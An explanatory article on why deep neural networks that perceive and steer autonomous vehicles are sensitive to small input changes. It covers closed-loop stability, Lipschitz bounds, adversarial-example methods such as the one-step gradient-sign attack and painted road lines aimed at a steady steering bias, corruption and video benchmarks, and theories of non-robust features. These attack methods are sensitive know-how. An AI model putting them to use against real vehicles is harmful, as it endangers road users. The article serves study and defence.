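# Instability of deep neural networks that perceive and steer for autonomous vehicles

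## What it means for a driving network to be unstable

An autonomous vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver for at least part of a journey. Many such vehicles rely on deep neural networks to interpret sensor data. A deep neural network uses layers of simple arithmetic steps to turn one array of numbers (such as a camera image) into another (such as a steering command or a list of nearby cars). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers set by training the network. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

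A network trained this way can be accurate on ordinary images and still change its output sharply when the image changes slightly. Machine-learning researchers often call this instability, but control engineers use the same word for a vehicle that fails to return to its path after something pushes it off. The first, sensitivity, is a property of the network alone, while the second, closed-loop instability, is a property of the network, the car and the road together. The two are easy to confuse because much of the worry about neural networks in cars is that sensitivity will cause closed-loop instability, but either can occur without the other.

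### How a car uses a network

*Autonomous Driving with Deep Learning* (Huang and Chen, 2020) sorts driving software into modular and end-to-end designs. In a modular design, a perception module takes data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with reflected laser light) and turns it into a description of the scene, including where the lanes run, where other vehicles are and how far away they are. Other software locates the car on a map and predicts where other road users will go. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller sets the steering, throttle and brake to follow it. An end-to-end design replaces most or all of these steps with one network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into steering, speed or a planned path.

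Much of the analysis of steering networks uses one small end-to-end design, which the chip company NVIDIA built as DAVE-2 and later renamed PilotNet. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes it in full. The network takes an image from a single front-facing camera and passes it through nine layers, which have about 250,000 weights in total. The first layer rescales the pixel values. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns. The last three are fully connected layers, in which every value feeds every unit of the next layer. The output is a single number, 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. The designers chose 1/r over r because a car driving straight has an infinite turning radius, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. They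 trained the network on data from about 72 hours of driving to minimise the squared difference between its output and the human driver's command.

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that a steering angle does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. Newer versions of PilotNet therefore output a trajectory instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The team trained these versions on labels of 100 points spaced one metre apart.

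Current research stacks are far larger. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced UniAD, which trains perception, prediction and planning together, with the planned path as the final goal. According to *VLP* (2024), UniAD first builds a bird's-eye view of the scene, then passes it to five modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy (which space is taken) and planning. *TinyBEV* (2025) puts UniAD's size at over 100 million weights, about 400 times that of DAVE-2. Its successor VAD describes the scene with vectors instead of a grid of cells, which reduces computation, according to *ALN-P3* (2025). The newest family, vision-language-action models, starts from networks trained on large collections of images and text. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) reports that some of these models emit driving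 actions as a sequence of discrete tokens and others as a continuous path. In *VLGA* (2026), Yao, Kurra and colleagues also train such a model to reconstruct the three-dimensional scene around the car, point by point, against LiDAR measurements.

### The driven car as a loop

One line of algebra holds the whole arrangement. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the driven car as

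x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

and the expression reads most easily from the inside out. The state x(t) lists what matters about the car at time step t: its position, heading and speed, the angle between its heading and the lane, and its cross-track error, which is its sideways distance from the line it should follow. The environment e stands for conditions such as lighting, fog and rain. Perception, h, takes the state and the environment and returns an estimate, for instance of the cross-track error. Control, g, converts the estimate into throttle, brake and steering. The vehicle's motion, f, takes the present state and those commands and gives the state one step later. That new state determines the next image, so every output of the network helps to choose the network's next input. Driving of this kind is closed-loop. Testing on recorded data, or offline testing, cuts the loop, because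 the next recorded image arrives whatever the network did with the last one.

The camera c turns the state and environment into an image z, and the network N turns the image into an estimate, so h(x, e) = N(c(x, e)). Sensitivity is a property of N, while closed-loop instability is a property of the whole loop, including f and g. A steering network like DAVE-2 has no boundary between h and g, because N outputs the command itself; Bojarski and colleagues note that they could not say which of its layers extract features and which act as the controller. With a network that outputs a path, g remains separate, as the software that follows the path.

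The model has two simplifications. Miao and colleagues hold e constant during a run, so the model can include flicker and passing shadows only if e is allowed to vary with time. Also, h depends only on the present state, so for a network with a memory of earlier frames, x must be expanded to include that memory.

Researchers also have to define when the car has failed. In their lane-keeping example, Miao and colleagues count a state as unsafe once the cross-track error reaches half the lane width, when half the car is already over the line. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, first subtract the car's width from the lane width. Their simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide and their car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres of room on each side.

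### Perturbations and sensitivity

A perturbation is any change to the network's input that leaves the correct output the same or nearly the same. For example, a thin haze over a straight road is a perturbation, but a bend in the road is not, because it changes how the car should steer.

A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the change within a stated size limit that moves the output most. For a network N with input z, it is the change δ that maximises ‖N(z+δ) − N(z)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the limit. The double bars denote a measure of size. To measure δ, researchers commonly use either the largest change to any single pixel value or the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A limit on the first allows faint changes to every pixel at once, while a limit on the second also allows strong changes to a few pixels.

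A corruption is a change to the input that nobody designed to fool the network, such as noise, blur, fog, glare or dirt on the lens. Corruptions can be large when measured pixel by pixel, since nightfall alters nearly the whole image, but they make up a tiny part of the space of possible changes. Ghalan and colleagues use this fact by rendering the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blending the two images with a single parameter s that runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). The network's input then varies along a line instead of in thousands of independent directions.

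Physical changes to the scene reach the network through the camera. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on a simulated road and searched for the positions and angles that most disturbed a steering network. Such a change is hard to describe as a δ on one image because the car sees the lines over many frames, from a changing viewpoint. The category also overlaps with the others, since the same black line could be an adversarial mark placed by an attacker or an accidental skid mark.

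A driving network's input changes from frame to frame even without fog or an attacker. DAVE-2 processes 30 frames a second, and the car and its surroundings hardly move in a thirtieth of a second. The correct output hardly changes either, so a jump in the network's output between neighbouring frames is evidence that the network is sensitive to small changes in its input during ordinary driving.

Sensitivity itself is a ratio. For two inputs z and z′ it is

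‖N(z′) − N(z)‖ / ‖z′ − z‖

or output change divided by input change. The global Lipschitz constant of the network is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of inputs. The local Lipschitz constant near an image z is the largest value over pairs that lie within some radius R of z. If the local constant is L, a change of size ε, with ε no larger than R, can move the output by at most L times ε.

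The global constant is safer than a local one but usually less useful, because one steep step makes it huge even if the network is nearly flat everywhere else and no camera will ever produce an image near the step. Local constants partly share this problem. Ghalan and colleagues observe that if a ball around a daytime image is large enough to contain the same view at night, it also contains images no camera can form.

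The robustness radius is the size of the smallest change to z that moves the output by more than a chosen tolerance τ. For a classifier, which assigns labels such as "stop sign", it is the size of the smallest change that switches the label. A local constant L guarantees a robustness radius of at least τ/L, as long as τ/L does not exceed R. For example, if τ is 0.012 steering units and L is 0.004 steering units per unit of image change, no image change smaller than 3 units can move the output by more than τ.

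None of these quantities should be zero in a useful network. A Lipschitz constant covers every change of input, including bends in the road, which a network must respond to. Ideally, the network would respond strongly to changes that matter for driving and weakly to perturbations, but a single constant does not measure these responses separately.

### Stability of the moving car

For the car, let d(t) measure how far its state is from the intended path at time t, in sideways distance and heading together. Let w be the size of the largest disturbance during the run. Disturbances include gusts of wind and bumps in the road, and also errors in the network's output. The closed loop is stable if

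d(t) ≤ β(d(0), t) + γ(w)

where β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with w. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. It packs two demands into one line. With no disturbance, γ vanishes and the car returns to its path from wherever it started. With a bounded disturbance, β fades and the deviation stays below a fixed limit. Proofs of such bounds usually rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling stored energy that falls as the car approaches its path.

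For a real car, the inequality can hold only when the starting deviation and the disturbance are both small enough. If the car turns so far that its camera faces a hedge, the image gives no useful information about the lane.

Stability in this sense does not guarantee safety. If γ(w) is one metre and the lane leaves 0.668 metres of room, the car is stable and still crosses the line. A car can also be safe without returning to its path. Miao and colleagues use the condition that the car, once inside a set of safe states, never leaves it, and a car that weaves gently within its lane forever meets this condition.

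### Low accuracy and failed training

Average accuracy measures neither kind of instability. It compares a network's outputs with correct answers on recorded images, and gives no information about slightly different images. It is also a poor guide to how well a network drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error on recorded data can differ dramatically when they drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether current offline tests reflect performance on the road.

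Closed-loop simulation can miss instability. In mid-2019 the PilotNet team found that its networks improved in a simulator built from real video while the car became less stable on the road. Bojarski and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how the simulator shifted the recorded view sideways to match the simulated car's position, which distorted anything standing above the ground. The networks had learned to steer by these distortions, some of them too subtle for a human to see. To measure the effect, the team recorded one highway twice, with the human driver keeping to the left edge of the lane and then the right, and checked whether the simulated car followed the human's offset. On a scale where 100% means copying the offset exactly, many networks scored above 50%. Training on hand-labelled lane centres instead of human trajectories brought the figure below 5%, and those networks drove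 well on the road.

In a third use of the word, "unstable training" means that the weights swing or diverge instead of settling, which shows up in the record of the training error before the car moves. Sensitivity and closed-loop instability concern a finished network whose weights no longer change. A network can also tolerate changes to its weights but not to its input. Bojarski and colleagues remark that a network usually still gives a usable output after a fair number of its weights are set to zero, which they count as a hazard because it hides bugs.

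### Three cases

A network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image has a global Lipschitz constant of zero and an infinite robustness radius, so it is perfect by every measure of sensitivity. Its average accuracy may also look acceptable, since long stretches of road are straight. Of the two simulated routes that Ghalan and colleagues use, the highway is 51 to 56% straight and the urban arterial 74 to 79%. The designers of DAVE-2 added extra curves to their training data to counter this bias towards driving straight. The network fails at once when it steers a car, because a car that starts one degree off the lane direction gets no correction and uses up 0.668 metres of sideways room after travelling about 38 metres. It would also pass the mathematical test that Ghalan and colleagues apply, which limits how far fog or darkness moves the steering from the network's own output on the clear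 image, so they first require each network to hold its lane in clear conditions.

A car can drive acceptably even when its network is sensitive to small changes in input. Bojarski and colleagues saw the path predicted by PilotNet jiggle from one frame to the next. The car still drove reasonably well because its mass and steering acted as a low-pass filter, responding to slow changes and smoothing out quick ones. Overall performance did suffer, and the predicted path became more stable after the team removed mislabelled examples from the training data. Similarly, when Ghalan and colleagues judged networks by the single worst frame, they rejected some that drove cleanly, so they switched to the average steering error along the route.

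The averaging works only if the errors alternate in sign. By their calculation, a bias of 0.84 degrees is enough to use up the car's room in the lane if it lasts 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour. An attacker will look for that kind of error. One quantity that Boloor and colleagues maximise is the sum of the steering angles over all the frames in which the painted line is visible, which favours steering errors in one direction. High sensitivity that does no harm in ordinary driving may therefore matter a great deal under attack.

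The last case is a smooth network that drives the car off the road. For example, a network might steer back toward the lane centre in proportion to the car's sideways offset, ignoring the car's heading. However gently it responds, the car reaches the centre line still pointing across it, overshoots, and swings back from the other side. In the simplest model of a car's motion, these swings never die out, and any delay between image and steering makes them grow.

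Before NVIDIA's engineers had a car they could steer by computer, they tested a steering network on a small wheeled robot on a bicycle path. The robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers attributed this to a gap in the training data, which included images shifted sideways, each paired with a steering command back to the centre, but none in which the vehicle pointed away from the direction of the path. After they added rotated images with matching corrections, the robot stayed on the path. Their explanation does not require the network to have responded sharply to a small change in its input, but they did not measure its sensitivity, so the test does not show that the network was smooth.

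## The evidence from image classification

Researchers first measured sensitivity in networks that sort images into categories. These classifiers are easier to test than driving networks because each image has a known correct label and the network's answer does not affect the next image. The experiments repeatedly use three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes (including automobiles and trucks), and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories.

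### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l. Solving this problem exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than l. They adjusted the number c, which sets the balance between the two, until the altered image received the label l. They named the results adversarial examples.

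The search succeeded on every network and image tested, with changes that people could hardly see. It made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel (the square root of the mean squared change), or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The team also built a car classifier on top of a network with about a billion weights, and found faint changes that made the classifier miss cars it had previously recognised.

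Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. One digit classifier misclassified only 1.54% of unaltered test images. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, but random noise of 0.3, more than four times as strong, caused errors on 4.3% of them. Harmful changes are evidently rare among all possible changes, so a tester who only adds random noise is unlikely to find one.

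Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on one network's particular training by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training a network of the same design on each. Adversarial images made for the first network caused an error rate of 5.9% in the second, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar strength. When the team scaled the changes up to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to 43% and 2.8%. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights may therefore still be able to attack it with images made for a substitute, although the images are much less effective against the target than against the substitute.

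Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They note that a small upper bound would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

Their search needed many passes through the network for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

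η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J is the training error on image x with correct label y, and θ is the weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the error grows as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever increases the error. If the error were linear near x, this perturbation would increase it as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε.

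At an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, the step changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, a strong classifier called a maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read them easily. On CIFAR-10, a similar network mislabelled 87.15% of the images at an ε of 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks behave almost linearly, an explanation the next section examines.

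Mixing such images into the training data, a method called adversarial training, reduced the maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result covers only the one-step attack. Later attacks take many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming the total change back to the limit, and they find failures that the one-step attack misses.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed faint patterns, each of which changes a network's label on most images, so a perturbation does not have to be tailored to one image.

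### Failures without an attacker

Classifiers also fail on changes that nobody chose to fool them. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by a pixel or so could change a network's answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, then built standard tests for ordinary changes. Their ImageNet-C collection applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, motion blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. A network's corruption error for one type, such as fog, is the sum of its error rates E over the five levels s, divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

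CE(fog) = Σₛ E(s, fog) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, fog)

The division keeps the hardest types from dominating the average over all 15. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so it measures how much accuracy each network loses because of the fog.

A network can improve on corruption error without improving on relative corruption error. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% on clean images to 80% in fog, while a newer network's rises from 25% to 65%. The newer network has a corruption error of 65/80, or 0.81, but its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 1, because fog raises both error rates by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the later ResNet classifiers. Their comparison does not cover the much larger vision models that came later.

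Their other collection, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or brightening. For most sequences, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the network's top label changes, but in the noise sequences each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame. Dividing the flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate. Neither score depends on the correct label, so a network that gave the same wrong answer throughout would get a perfect score of zero, much like the steering network that always outputs "straight ahead".

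Of these tests, video is the closest to driving, and its changes from frame to frame are real rather than simulated. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested about a dozen network designs on neighbouring video frames and found that more accurate networks were also more robust. The best classifiers lost only about 3% in accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Nobody checked whether the scene had changed in that time, so even this small loss might have come from fast motion.

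In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues added a human check that neighbouring video frames looked alike. They picked one frame from each video, took up to ten frames on either side, and had four annotators compare each neighbour with the original. The annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs and discarded about a fifth, mostly because of visible motion, blur or a change of background. This left 3,139 sets of near-identical frames from two video collections. A network failed a set if it misclassified any of the roughly 20 frames.

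Across the classifiers tested, the median drop in accuracy from the original frame to the worst one was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. Even after further training on video, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the harder collection. The human review had reduced the drops by less than two points, so real changes in the scene explain little of the effect.

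These drops are far larger than the 3% in the earlier test mainly because of the scoring, which gives each network about 20 chances to fail on every video. A 16-point drop therefore does not mean that 16% of frames go wrong. The effect of one bad frame in a car depends on the software that receives it. A tracker that combines many frames may ignore a single mistake.

Shankar and colleagues also tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that counts a detection as correct only if the label is right and the box overlaps the true one enough. One common detector's score fell from 62.8 to 48.8 on the worst frames. When the team scored only the boxes, it still fell from 76.6 to 64.2. The networks were therefore misplacing objects as well as misnaming them, which matters for driving because a planner relies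 on the positions of other vehicles.

### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under these attacks. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacks can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The limit in the ImageNet ranking is 4/255. One CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, with standard training, labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

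*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with classifiers that had no such training. For each dataset, the table gives the most robust model and the best ordinary classifier.

| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
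| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Both robust models date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard in mid-2026. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models had risen from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Robustness lowers accuracy by less than the table suggests, because the best ordinary classifiers often differ from the robust ones in design as well. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models were on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design.

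Larger networks and more data would help, but probably not enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on artificial images of varying quantity and quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

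L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a measure of error on test images that combines performance on their clean and attacked versions, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, whereas E remains however large they become.

The team used the formulas to choose better training settings, and their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. The team estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes that training methods stay the same.

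The predicted ceiling led the team to examine the attacked images. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the best network misclassified under attack. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of something else. If people could label all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49%.

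Three colleagues are a small sample, but the finding affects how to read the leaderboard. A change that turns a picture of a horse into a picture of something else also changes the correct output, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used here. Some of the missing 25 points on CIFAR-10 therefore reflect flaws in the test rather than in the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how often this happens on ImageNet, where the images are larger and the permitted change is half as large.

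### Whether such changes occur on roads

One objection is that these results matter to a car only if someone attacks it, because a camera does not adjust thousands of pixels in the exact pattern that most confuses a network. Shankar and colleagues agree that carefully crafted perturbations "are unlikely to occur naturally in the real world". The 2013 noise experiments support this, since random changes much larger than the adversarial ones did little harm.

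The corruption and video results count against the broader claim that sensitivity is harmless without an attacker, because fog and blur occur on roads and every camera produces neighbouring frames. But accuracy falls much less in these tests than under attack. The best video classifier got 70.2% of its worst frames right, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets none of its attacked images right. The videos also came from general collections rather than cameras on cars, so the exact figures may not apply to driving.

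Protection against one kind of change often does little against another. Shankar and colleagues tested the network that was then the most robust to small pixel attacks on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 40.8% on the worst video frames, a slightly smaller drop than that of ordinary networks, but it was less accurate than most of them to begin with. Training on noisy or blurred images did not help much either. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already defeated still made networks considerably more robust to common perturbations. A robust accuracy of 62% on ImageNet is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network will perform in fog.

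### From labels to steering commands

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so its answer can flip when the scores barely move. If "truck" scores 0.51 and "bus" 0.49, shifting 0.02 from "truck" to "bus" reverses the label. An equally small shift inside a steering network might turn the wheel by a fraction of a degree. A high error rate under attack therefore does not show that the scores moved far. The confidence figures from 2014 are better evidence of large changes, because when a network is 97% confident in a wrong label, its scores have moved well past the point where the label flipped.

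Classification tests can also miss changes that would matter in a car. A classifier's scores may drift without changing the top label, so the test records no error. In a steering network, the same drift directly changes the steering command, and even a small steady bias can take the car out of its lane. Measuring robustness for steering therefore requires a tolerance τ, and a tolerance that suits a wide, straight road may be too loose for a narrow bend.

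Some driving models output actions as discrete tokens, which are in effect labels, so results from classification apply more directly to them. However, robust accuracy counts all wrong tokens equally, even though a switch between two tokens for nearly equal steering angles is harmless and a switch from "left" to "right" could be disastrous.

An error rate does not show whether the mistakes are scattered or come in a row and all steer the car toward the same kerb.

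## Why accurate networks are sensitive

Ordinary training does not penalize large changes in output between two images that look alike, so a sensitive network can score as well as a smooth one. Training regularly produces sensitive networks, and researchers have offered four main explanations. One concerns how thousands of inputs add up, another concerns fragile patterns in the training data, and the other two are theorems about networks too small for the data they must fit.

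### Many small effects add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose such a model steers a car from the same input as DAVE-2, an image of 66 by 200 pixels with three colour values each. That makes n = 39,600 numbers, and the steering output is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The smallest change an 8-bit image can record is one grey level. If every input changes by one level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. When all the weights have the same size m, s typically changes by m√39,600, or about 199m. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one, which changes s by 39,600m. This worst-case change is about 199 times as large as the typical random one, although no pixel changes by more than one level in either case.

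If random noise of one grey level typically moved the steering by a harmless 0.01 degrees, the worst-case change would move it by 1.99 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that a steady bias of less than half that is enough to take their simulated car out of its lane in under two seconds.

The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. It falls to about 159 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it is at most 20 if only 400 inputs have any weight. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that gives some weight to nearly every pixel.

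Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument from linear models to deep networks on the premise that deep networks are nearly linear. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Designers favour such units because they make networks easier to train. The team also showed that the weakness does not depend on depth. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel.

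*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the added premise. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper reports that test images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that a step in the adversarial direction crosses more boundaries than a step in a random direction. It concludes that the linear explanation is false. The result rules out exact linearity, but the effects can still add up if the slopes in neighbouring regions are similar.

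For small changes, the slopes do seem similar enough. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many CIFAR-10 networks by different methods and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient, which measures its slope at the unaltered image, predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, even though the attacks took several steps.

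Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the estimate of how fast the effect grows. In the original argument, the worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, which assumes that the weights stay the same size as d increases. But engineers start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, typically proportional to 1/√d, to keep the unit's total in a workable range. Each input then contributes about ε/√d to the worst-case change, for a total of ε√d.

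They proved this square-root growth for ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof covers only networks with their starting weights, before training, and excludes residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. The gradients grew in line with √d, which increases eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, while accuracy stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the network rather than the images.

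Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Nobody has measured on the road how vulnerability changes with camera resolution, but if the square-root rule held for driving networks without such training, a network that used every number in a full-HD colour frame would be about 12.5 times as vulnerable as DAVE-2 to changes of the same size per pixel. Such a frame contains about 6.2 million numbers, 157 times as many as DAVE-2's input.

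The additive argument explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but it does not show that the effect is inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough units can represent a function that is flat around every training image. The argument therefore does not explain why training tends to produce weights that leave the network sensitive to small changes. The next explanation is based on the data.

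### Features that predict well but break easily

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The label y is +1 or −1, which could stand for "steer left" and "steer right". One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is a tiny signal, ηy, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

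A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the noise to 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that relies on the weak features is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature. With 39,600 weak features, η is 0.015. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.03 against the label reverses the average and pushes the classifier's accuracy below 1%. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

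Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this problem a classifier's accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19 times its error rate on unaltered data. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data does not help, because the limit applies even to the best possible classifier.

One objection is that real images may not resemble the artificial problem, because people seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, ordinary training may lead a network to use the brittle features.

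Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For labels of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average of

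min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)

is also positive, so that it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, and a network will therefore pick up features of either kind.

To test whether networks learn from non-robust features, the team created a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose a different label, added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label, and stored the altered image under the new label. An image of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

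In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random, so the visible content of an image gave almost no information about its label. In the other, the labels followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. A network that relied on visible content in this second version would learn the wrong labels and do badly on ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

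| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels, perturbed images | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels by a fixed rule, perturbed images | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that predict the correct class in ordinary photographs, and the new networks learned them. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of visible features in the perturbations could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. These traces do not explain the fixed-rule result, because there the visible features predict the wrong class.

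A companion experiment removed fragile features instead. The team constructed new training images that produced nearly the same values as the originals in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave a classifier with good accuracy and substantial robustness. When the team built the images from an ordinary network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Sensitivity therefore depends partly on the patterns in the training data, even when the training method stays the same.

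The feature explanation also accounts for attacks that transfer between networks, which Szegedy and colleagues had observed in 2013. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs. The designs that learned best from the fixed-rule images were also fooled most often by attacks built on another network.

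Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that some fragile patterns that look meaningless on their own are entangled with features people can recognise. If so, a designer could not always remove the fragile patterns without losing something useful.

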